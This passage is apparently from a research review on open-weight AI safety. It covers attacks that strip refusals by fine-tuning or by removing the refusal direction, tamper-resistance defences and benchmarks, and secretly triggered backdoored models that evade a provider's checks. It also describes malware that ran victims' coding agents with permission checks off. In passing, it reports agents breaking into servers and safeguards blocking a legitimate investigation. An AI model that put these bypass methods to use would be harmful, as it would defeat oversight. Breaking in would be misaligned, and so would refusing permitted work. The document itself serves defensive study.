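These papers used different models, test questions and attackers, so their figures can't rank the defences. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, ran a common test of seven defences on eight models with between one and 14 billion parameters. One of the seven was their own method, INSEP, which trains the model so that harmful and harmless requests overlap along the refusal direction. It minimises a measure of separation:

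$$d = \frac{(m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}})^2}{v_{\text{harmful}} + v_{\text{harmless}}}$$

In this formula, $m$ is each set's average score along the direction and $v$ is the variance of those scores. In the two-number example above, the averages were 6.4 and 1.4. With variances of 1, that gives a separation of 12.5, and narrowing the gap from 5 to 1 would cut it to 0.5. Without the division, the model could reduce the measured separation just by shrinking all its activations. Other parts of the training preserve the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless questions.

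The test used five attacks, four that edited the weights and one that prefilled the reply. Brugere and colleagues also checked whether the defended models still worked, since a model that produces gibberish scores well on harm. Their composite score multiplies one minus the average harm by the worst of three behaviour scores (coherence, directness and willingness to answer harmless questions) and by the share of MMLU performance that survives. The results for Qwen2.5-7B include several of the methods described above:

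| Defence | Average harm over five attacks | Answers that address the question | Composite score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 99% | 0.47 |
| INSEP | 0.08 | 99.5% | 0.86 |
| ART | 0.35 | 97% | 0.61 |
| Refusal aliases | 0.06 | 53% | 0.42 |
| ReFAT | 0.70 | 99% | 0.29 |

Refusal aliases had the lowest harm in the table, but only because the model often failed to give a usable answer to anything. ReFAT made the model worse than no defence. Every method except INSEP scored below the undefended version on at least one of the eight models. ART did so on two and ReFAT on five.

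INSEP had the best average score on all eight models, but its inventors designed the test and ran the competing methods at default settings. They left out three other defences (DeepRefusal, longer refusals and decoys) and did not test fine-tuning attacks. The simulated attackers found the refusal direction using example requests that largely overlapped with those in INSEP's training. The researchers also did not test an attacker who optimises a new direction against the defended model, and decoys lost most of their advantage against an attacker who adapted in a similar way.

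All of these experiments scored written answers to harmful questions, not tool calls. Models refuse less once they have tools, so a defence that preserves refusal in conversation could preserve much less of it in an agent.

Young compared older and newer open-weight models in five pairs and found that refusal was not uniformly harder to remove from the newer ones. This suggests that protections like these have not become standard.

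## Twenty-one open-weight models tested against tampering

An attacker needs some knowledge of a model's internals to remove the refusal direction. Fine-tuning requires only examples and a training program, and it can also weaken refusal by accident when a developer adapts a model to harmless work. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, some deliberate and some accidental, and found that each model was vulnerable to at least one kind.

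### How fine-tuning erodes refusal

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the answers in a set of examples more likely. It minimises

$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(a_i \mid u_i)$$

where $u_i$ is a request, $a_i$ is the example answer and $\theta$ stands for the weights. An answer to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the sum, and raising the probability to 0.5 cuts that to 0.7. Nothing in the formula protects refusal. If the examples comply with harmful requests, training pushes directly against it. If they are harmless, nothing holds refusal in place while the weights move.

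Qi, Zeng and colleagues measured both effects on two models in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They gave each model 330 prohibited requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers with the worst rating.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
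| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of everyday instructions and answers. The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service cost less than $0.20.

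A later paper, *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), suggests that fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples can make a model less safe. Choosing examples whose effect on the weights conflicted least with safety did less damage than choosing them at random, but attacks on the tuned models still succeeded more than 52% of the time.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) summarises several explanations for why further training can undo safety training. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, or a small share of the weights, so a small change can undo it. A model may also drift back towards its original training, which used far more data. Other researchers focus on the new training examples, particularly how closely they resemble the safety training data.

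Training on something as remote from safety as maths problems can affect refusal. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), the first updates may leave the directions that matter for safety almost untouched, but the curvature of the training objective then bends the training path towards them.

A toy model with two weights illustrates this. Let $x$ matter for the new task and $y$ for refusal, let both start at 0, and let the training loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-x)^2 + xy$. The slope of the loss in the $y$ direction is $x$, which is 0 at the start. With a step size of 0.5, the first step moves $x$ to 0.5 and leaves $y$ at 0. The slope in the $y$ direction is then 0.5, so the second step moves $y$ to −0.25. A developer who checked only the first step would have concluded that the new task was unrelated to refusal.

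### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench because researchers had been testing their defences with different attacks and measures of harm. The 21 models they tested come from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Some are base models, which continue a text and have not yet been trained as chat assistants, and others are the finished chat versions.

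Five of the 21 models are copies of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other teams had hardened and published. One uses ReFAT, the defence that trains a model to refuse without its refusal direction. Another uses circuit breakers, a method from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) that changes the model's internal representation of harmful content so that it can't complete a harmful answer. The other three use CRL, which extends that idea; LAT, which trains the model while an adversary disturbs its activations; and TAR, which trains it against simulated fine-tuning.

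Two of the nine kinds of tampering imitate accidents by fine-tuning the model on harmless text. One adjusts all the weights, and the other uses LoRA, a technique that trains only a small add-on and takes less computation. Three more use openly harmful examples, one with full fine-tuning, one with LoRA and one with the examples translated into French. Another three, which the researchers call jailbreak-tuning, combine harmful examples with wording that people use to get around a model's refusals. The last manipulates the model's internal representations as it runs, without changing the weights.

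An attack that fails with some settings may succeed with others, and someone who has the weights can keep trying in private. The researchers therefore ran each fine-tuning attack 40 times on each model, for a total of 6,720 runs, using a program that searched for the most harmful settings. They used fixed settings for the attack on internal representations because it took so much compute.

They scored harm with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic grader. The grader, GPT-4o-mini, records whether the model refused and rates how specific and convincing its answer was. StrongREJECT combines these into a score from 0 to 1.

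The researchers measured each model's ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten possible answers per question. They excluded any run that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value, so a model that started at 0.45 had to keep at least 0.405. The reported result is the highest harm score among the remaining runs.

Without the limit, the search tends to select models that have lost much of their ability. When Hossain and colleagues set it to maximise harm regardless of ability, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged agrees to harmful requests but may not be capable enough to help with them, so its harm score overstates the danger. A realistic attacker wants a model that complies and is still capable.

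### Every model failed

The worst-case harm score was above 0.74 for all 21 models, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of the 21 models, with an average score of 0.84. Full fine-tuning on plainly harmful examples averaged 0.82 and LoRA 0.81, so an attacker loses little by using the simplest method.

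Harmless fine-tuning also raised harm, but by less: Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 afterward. This figure probably overstates what an honest developer should expect, because the search picked the run that produced the most harmful model out of 40.

Small models looked somewhat more resistant only because they were less capable. After malicious tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average harm score of 0.76 and Qwen3-8B-Base had 0.84, although they refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time). The smaller model gave vaguer and less convincing answers.

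Training a model as a chat assistant had no consistent effect on its resistance. The chat version of Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76, against 0.84 for its base version. But in the Llama family, the chat versions did worse than the base versions, mainly because they had learned to answer well and kept that skill after tampering.

After malicious tampering, four of the five hardened models refused in 9% to 13% of cases, about as rarely as the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct. CRL gave some protection against accidents, lowering average harm after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26, but it did not change the average under malicious attacks.

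TAR did better, lowering the worst case from 0.88 to 0.76, and the attacked model still refused 38% of the time. But even before any attack, its MMLU-Pro score was only about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model and 0.10 for random guessing. TAR often failed to give its answer in the requested format, but a second grader that allowed for this raised the score only to 0.24, so most of the loss was not due to formatting.

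The ability limit also makes TAR easier to attack. The limit is relative to each model's starting point, so the attacker has to preserve only nine-tenths of 0.18. A harm score of 0.76 from such a weak model is probably less worrying than the same score from a more capable one. But a developer gains little from protecting a model this way, because honest users get the damaged version while an attacker can download an unprotected model of the same size.

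### How TAR trains against a simulated attacker

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, start from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard and train it in two nested loops. The inner loop plays the attacker. It takes a copy of the current model and fine-tunes it for 64 steps on data that would undo the safeguard. The outer loop measures how unsafe the attacked copy has become and adjusts the original so that the next attack will do less damage. The full objective is

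$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack} \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the model after a simulated attack drawn from the training set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over those attacks. In the version that protects refusal, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is low when the attacked copy is still more likely to refuse than to give a harmful answer. The second term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, is low when the model predicts ordinary text well and its activations on that text stay close to the starting model's. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between resistance and usefulness.

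The outer loop could adjust the original exactly only by computing how each change carries through all the attacker's steps. TAR instead approximates this by treating the attacker's change as a fixed offset. Suppose a weight is 5 and the simulated attack moves it to 2. If the attacked copy would be safer at 2.5, TAR moves the original from 5 to 5.5. This assumes the next attack will again subtract about 3.

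The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. In a version of TAR that withholds hazardous knowledge, the researchers first tried to maximize the attacker's training loss, but the model learned to raise that loss for only the first few steps, after which the attacker quickly recovered. They got protection along the whole simulated attack by instead training the attacked copy to spread its predictions as evenly as possible.

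That version was more successful. The team tested it against up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of which ran for 500 steps, well over the 64 used in training. On multiple-choice biosecurity questions, where guessing scores 25%, the model averaged 35.2% after the attacks, compared with 70.5% for an undefended model. The defended model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 67.3 to 54.7.

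The results for refusal were much weaker. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR (the paper's text gives 61.7%) and 72.5% against the ordinary model. TAR scored 6.3 on MT-Bench, compared with 8.1 for the ordinary model. Circuit breakers kept conversation quality almost intact, but after tampering, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time, more often than against the ordinary model. The small effect that Hossain and colleagues found is therefore roughly what one would expect from the original paper.

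### Booster and the weakened attack

*Booster* (2024) describes a cheaper relative of TAR that simulates a single harmful step. It adds a penalty for how much that step helps the attacker:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda \big[\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_h(\theta')\big]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary training loss that keeps the model safe and useful, $\mathcal{L}_h$ is the model's loss on harmful answers, and $\theta'$ is the model after the simulated step. If the step cuts the harmful loss from 4.0 to 3.0, the bracket equals 1. Training might shrink it to 0.1, but an attacker who kept making progress at that rate would need only ten steps to lower the loss by 1.0.

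Hossain and colleagues reimplemented Booster, TAR and five other defences, and applied each to three models with 8 billion parameters. None protected the models effectively with the settings its inventors recommended. With Booster and three others, average harm on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B was within 0.04 of the undefended average. TAR lowered average harm from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine ruined the Llama models' ability, reducing their MMLU-Pro scores to between 0.07 and 0.09, and average harm was still at least 0.70.

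Some of these failures may come from the reimplementation. The team could not get RSN-Tune, one of the seven, to show any benefit, even with its inventors' code. They traced much of CTRL's damage to its training data or settings rather than to the method itself.

Several of the defences were designed for weaker attackers, so Hossain and colleagues retested Booster and a version of TAR against a weaker LoRA attack, with fewer training steps and only 2% harmful examples. They searched for the defence settings that best resisted this attack. Booster cut the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the chat version of Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, every combination of model, defence and settings still had a harm score of at least 0.82.

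The weakened attack is unrealistic for someone who has the weights, because they have no reason to dilute the harmful data. It better represents a customer of a fine-tuning service hiding a few harmful examples among many harmless ones, or a developer including some by mistake. A defence like Booster may be worth having in those cases.

### Why a defence against simulated attacks may fail against real ones

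TAR's objective averages over the attacks in $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$, so a low average doesn't guarantee resistance to attacks outside that set. Tamirisa and colleagues found that their models resisted LoRA-style fine-tuning and some unfamiliar learning rates less reliably, and they acknowledged that TAR was sensitive to the attacks simulated in training. They also showed that they could patch particular weaknesses, but a developer can't patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

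Qi and a different group of colleagues re-examined TAR and another defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They found that changes to the test as small as a new random seed or a different training program overturned some of the original conclusions, and they cautioned against relying too heavily on such defences.

Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, changed only how long the attacker trained. They reviewed 15 defences and argued that each protects against only a limited range of attacks, such as those that make small changes to the weights or resemble a short simulated attack. Longer training eventually takes the model outside that range. Developers cannot solve this by simulating longer attacks, because the attacker chooses how long to train after the model is released.

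They then ran the same harmful fine-tuning on four models, testing six defences one at a time on each model at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, and its StrongREJECT score rose by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

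One defence, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr-7B, where harm never exceeded 0.069. But VAA had already lowered that model's ability score from 0.664 to 0.425. In some other runs harm rose only as ability fell, so the attacker did not always end up with a useful model. Zloczower and colleagues ran each combination once and did not include TAR. A longer attack than any they tried might also have broken VAA on Zephyr.

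### What the 21 models leave out

None of the 21 models has more than 8 billion parameters and five are research variants, although the University of Waterloo's news release about TamperBench, *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models*, calls them "leading". There is less evidence on larger models. In a shorter search with harmful LoRA fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, each higher than the score of its 8-billion-parameter relative. Larger size gave no protection in these two cases, but the largest open-weight models are much bigger than either.

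TamperBench also tests only defences that try to preserve refusal. A model might do better if its developer filtered the dangerous material out of the original training data, so that the model never learned it. Like the tests of refusal-direction defences, TamperBench scores written answers, not an agent's tool calls.

Developers rarely publish tampering tests of their own models. As of August 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release.

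### What a fine-tuning service can check

A company that fine-tunes a closed model for its customers receives the training data, runs the training and keeps the tuned model on its own servers. It can therefore apply defences before, during and after fine-tuning, the three stages by which *Antibody* (2026) classifies them. A developer that publishes its model's weights can use only the defences applied before fine-tuning.

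The most obvious check is to screen the customer's examples. In 2023, Qi and colleagues ran three moderation tools over their 100 harmful examples. The tools flagged 4% to 17% of the requests and 17% to 27% of the answers, and OpenAI's screening for its fine-tuning service stopped none of the examples. GPT-4, acting as a judge, flagged all 100, so a better filter was already possible. They told OpenAI about the results before publication, and the company's checks may well have changed since.

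A provider can also mix safety examples into every training job. When Qi and colleagues added 100 safety examples to their 100 harmful ones, the share of answers with the worst rating fell from 91.8% to 23.0%. When they added 1,000 to the Alpaca dataset, the share fell from 31.8% to 22.1%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

The provider can test the tuned model and refuse to deploy it if it fails. This catches accidental damage, which an honest customer has no reason to hide. But a malicious customer can train a model to pass ordinary tests and misbehave only when a request contains a secret signal. One such model gave the worst-rated answers to 4.2% of ordinary test requests and 63.3% of requests with the signal.

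Better filters cannot fully solve the problem. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) showed in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that a dataset can teach a model something harmful even though every example in it is harmless on its own. As in a decomposition attack, the harm comes from the combination. A filter that checks one example at a time cannot detect it, and making the filter stricter only blocks more honest customers. The same is true of a filter that checks the tuned model's answers one at a time.

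The provider therefore has to judge the fine-tuning job as a whole. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an agent that examines the dataset, the original model and the tuned model, and uses what it finds in the data to decide how to probe the tuned model. The agent detected some attacks that used encoded training data, but at a false positive rate of 1% it caught only half of the malicious jobs.

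Someone would have to review the honest jobs it flagged, and the malicious customers it missed would get their models. But the provider would still be hosting those models, so it could withdraw them if later use showed that the customers were malicious.

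## Releasing a model on the assumption that its refusals will be removed

No model in TamperBench withstood every kind of tampering, so a developer who publishes weights should expect someone to remove the refusals. Two research teams started from that assumption in 2025. One left dangerous material out of the training data, so that removing the refusals would give users less harmful information. The other, at OpenAI, removed the refusals from its own model before release and measured what the model could then do.

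### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

An attacker who removes a model's refusals gets access to whatever the model learned during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict a huge collection of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop a model from learning a hazardous subject in the first place. They chose biology relevant to weapons, and used published, fairly harmless material as a stand-in for the dangerous kind.

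Reading hundreds of millions of documents with a capable model would take too much computation, so the researchers built a filter with two stages. The first stage searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier reads the remaining documents and discards those it scores as hazardous. Running the classifier took 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

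The blocklist flagged about 84 of every 1,000 documents in the main training set. In a smaller set with more specialised text, used at the end of training, it flagged about 94 of every 1,000. The classifier classified 44 of those 94 as harmless and discarded the other 50.

The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on the unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, they removed everything the blocklist flagged. For the "weak filter" model, they filtered the main training set the same way, but in the final 50 billion tokens they kept flagged documents that the classifier labeled harmless. Both filters removed a good deal of ordinary science, because the team preferred removing too much to missing something.

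O'Brien and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so a model can score well above chance without knowing any biology. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

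The filtered models showed no apparent loss on tests of reading, everyday reasoning and general knowledge outside biology. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

### What the filtered models withstood

To simulate an attacker, the team fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the subject, whereas safeguards added after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps.

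Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia articles did not increase the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breakers, which are added after pretraining.

This attack is still small compared with the model's original training, which used about 1,800 times as much text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more at little extra cost. They suspect that good training data would be harder to get. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and producing actually dangerous material could require scarcer expertise. Nobody has measured how much such material an attacker would need.

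Filtering training data seems to limit what a model knows but not prevent harmful behaviour. Other teams removed toxic text and found that their models were sometimes easier to manipulate, even after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a willingness to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on any particular fact. If so, a filtered model that has lost its refusals will still try to help an attacker, but it will know less about the filtered subject.

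The team also tried teaching the models false biology. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and further training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

### Agents can look up what they were never taught

A filtered model can still use information someone gives it during a task. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and asked each one with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Adding circuit breakers made them worse at using it, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage.

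This matters for agents because an agent with a search tool adds passages to its own input as it works. O'Brien and colleagues reply that such an agent probably gives an attacker little extra help, since the attacker could have run the same search. That is a good answer when the missing piece is one fact on one web page, but a weaker one when the agent finds dozens of sources, reconciles them and applies the result over a long task, because the filter leaves those general skills intact. The experiment can't settle the question, since the models only answered single questions and weren't trained as chatbots or agents.

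Cyber skills are even harder to filter out. A filter can remove papers on a branch of biology without making the model a worse programmer, but a defender looking for a flaw to repair needs much the same knowledge as an attacker looking for one to exploit. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem for data filtering. In OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, agents that failed at hacking exercises usually did so because of general weaknesses, such as poor time management, clumsy use of tools or giving up too early. A model can overcome these weaknesses without learning more about hacking, so filtering out hacking material would not prevent it from improving at these exercises.

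### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the larger of its two versions to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They argued that developers had been testing the wrong thing, because how often the released model refuses is a poor guide to what an attacker could do after changing it.

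They imagined a skilled team with expert data, strong training software and at least $1 million to spend on computing, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first trained the model to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in each field with tools such as a web browser for biology and a terminal for hacking exercises.

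OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether an attacker could bring the model up to "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat. It also addresses whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

For the first question, the researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below High. In biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent an attacker who had misled the model into answering everything. For the second question, they compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

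| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the harmful training | Large gains on many tests, partly because the model stopped refusing | Slight gain on the hardest exercises, within the margin of error |
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of four internal tests and worse on the other three; similar on average across four outside tests | Equal or worse on every test |
| Compared with other open models | Generally the most capable, often by a small margin | Not tested |
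| Remaining weakness | Worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures | Completed none of the simulated networks without hints |

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities of open models, and the company went ahead with it.

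OpenAI had also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but with less effect. It reused an existing filter for hazardous material and cut several biology datasets to about half their size. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. The most likely reason for the difference from *Deep Ignorance* is how much each team removed. A model can still learn most of a dataset's content from half of it, but O'Brien and colleagues removed nearly every document that used the relevant vocabulary. Casper and colleagues suspect that the details of the filter also matter, but say that developers publish too little about their filters for a precise comparison.

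### How much the test can establish

A test like this gives a lower bound on the worst case, because a real attacker may find something the testers missed. Wallace and colleagues list several changes that might have elicited more capability from gpt-oss, including more expert data, better software around the agent and further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out. Repeated attempts would also help, and the researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each of the hardest hacking exercises to solve 75% of them. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but would risk being noticed on a live system.

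The researchers gave harmful training only to gpt-oss, so their comparison with other open models probably understated what those models could do and overstated how much gpt-oss added. A relative standard can also let the danger grow in small steps. Suppose a developer may release any model that scores no more than three points above the best open model on a test of dangerous ability. Ten releases could each pass and together raise the score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend judging absolute risk as well.

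CFG's *Can open weight models ever be safe* criticises OpenAI's approach for relying on a moving target and the company's own framework, with no external oversight. This is a fair criticism of who made the decision, since OpenAI set the threshold, judged the result and published the weights. However, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, did help to run the four outside tests.

The result can also go out of date while the weights remain available. In two years, better tools for running agents may make the same model more capable, and OpenAI will be unable to undo the release.

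### Releases since gpt-oss

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. CFG notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable tests. Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported such a test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats harmful fine-tuning as a necessary part of assessing an open model's worst case, but accepts that nobody knows how to estimate that worst case rigorously.

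Z.AI, a Chinese developer, took a more cautious route in 2026 with GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners examine the model in controlled settings, then opened access through its own service, and published the weights last. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) presents this as a good example of staged release, though Z.AI co-wrote the framework and so is partly describing its own conduct. The framework calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release", but its account of GLM-5.3 mentions only "safety evaluations".

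ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that Anthropic, a competitor, later weakened GLM-5.3's refusals and found that the model kept most of its ability. Staging a release gives defenders time to prepare but doesn't make the refusals harder to remove once the weights are public.

### Proposed duties for developers and hosts

Some counter-terrorism specialists want every developer of a leading open-weight model to try removing the model's refusals before release and to publish the results. They argue that if the refusals are easy to remove and the model is highly capable, the developer should restrict or cancel the release.

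Current models would probably all fail the first half of that test. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported that Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, and every model stripped of its refusals failed. Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 before its refusals were removed and about 3 afterwards. If every current model would fail, a rule based on refusal removal alone would in effect ban open weights. The decision would therefore have to depend mostly on capability, which OpenAI tried to measure. Publishing the results would still be useful, because it would show whether any defence was improving and stop developers from presenting refusals as lasting protection.

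Tse and colleagues base their release rules on the assumption that people will tamper with the model. A developer may publish the weights in full only if the risk is acceptable both for the original model and for versions that someone has stripped of refusals or fine-tuned for harm. If the risk is tolerable only with further safeguards, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. If the risk crosses one of the framework's red lines, the developer should suspend the release. They also argue that the threshold for dangerous abilities should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of an open model can't monitor users or close accounts. They leave the exact threshold to an overall judgement, and the framework is not binding.

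Tse and colleagues, who are counter-terrorism specialists, point out that one expert team can remove a model's refusals and share the result with people who could not have done so themselves. They would therefore extend duties to the sites that distribute model files and to the companies that run models for paying customers.

Distribution sites already have rules but don't always apply them consistently. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, removed one marketed for cyberattacks while many similar ones stayed up. Stricter enforcement would make stripped models harder to find, though people could share them elsewhere. Companies that run models for users have more control over the use of the largest ones, because few people own the hardware these require, whereas a small model can run on a home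 computer.

It is uncertain how much harm these duties would prevent. Tech Against Terrorism measured what the models would output, not whether anyone could act on it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, it found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups were using the models.

Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA for organisations that run open models for legitimate work. The two companies advise these organisations to check a cryptographic signature to confirm that a downloaded model is the one its developer published, since someone may have altered it along the way. They also advise them to supply the safeguards that a closed provider would normally run. This helps an honest company that might otherwise deploy a model whose refusals have been removed without knowing it, but an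 attacker will ignore the advice.

### The case for open weights

Many people working on these problems want open weights to continue. Casper and colleagues value open weights because they spread power more widely and let people outside the leading companies study advanced models. They cite DeepSeek R1, whose release allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. The experiments that found the refusal direction also needed access to a model's activations, which closed providers don't normally give. O'Brien and colleagues released their filtered and unfiltered models so that others could examine what filtering changes inside a model.

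Tse and colleagues mention other benefits, largely unrelated to safety research, for users whose sensitive data has to stay on particular premises, speakers of languages that commercial developers might neglect, and communities in developing regions that could not otherwise study and adapt advanced models.

Security teams also have a practical reason to want a model whose limits they control. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to use leading closed models in its investigation. The models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

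In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They accepted that the risks were real but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Some signatories profit from the wide use of open models, including NVIDIA, which sells the chips that run them. The Hugging Face case still supports their argument. But *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that attackers may study open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so a release can also make other companies' safeguards easier to defeat.

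Much of the disagreement is about whether defenders will adapt faster than attackers, and the answer may differ between biology and cybersecurity. A company can patch its software within days of learning about a flaw, but a country can't improve its defences against disease that quickly. That is a reason to set a stricter limit for biology, where the evidence for filtering is also strongest.

When the answer is unclear, a developer can start with restricted access and publish the weights later, but it can't recall weights it has already published. Tse and colleagues suggest letting approved researchers download the model in the meantime. This would preserve much of the research value, but the developer would choose who gets to examine its work. Every approved user would also have to keep the files secure, since a single leak would have the same effect as a full release.

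## Tampering with the settings, skills and files an agent runs on

An agent depends not only on its model's weights but also on ordinary files on the user's computer, such as its permission settings and instructions for particular jobs. Someone who can change these files, or start the agent with different options, can loosen its constraints without changing the model.

### Malware that ran its victims' own agents

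On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building software, on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. Nx had about six million installs a week. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' account of the attack, the attackers exploited a flaw in the project's automated workflows and stole the token that authorised new releases. The malicious versions were available for four hours.

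Once installed, the malicious Nx packages searched the developer's computer for sensitive data and uploaded it to public repositories on GitHub, a site where developers store code. They also tried to make AI coding agents already on the machine do some of the searching. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package* lists Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and Amazon's coding agent among the targets, and reports that the malware started them with their permission checks off. The malware could do this with options that vendors offer to people who want an agent to work without interruptions. The models could still have refused, but looking through files is routine work for a coding agent.

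TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak* counts more than 1,400 public repositories of stolen data. An Nx extension for a popular code editor installed the new version automatically for some victims. Safety's *Attack on NPM targets developers using Nx Build Ecosystem* records that from 28 August, after npm had removed the packages, attackers used stolen tokens to enter victims' GitHub accounts and make private repositories public.

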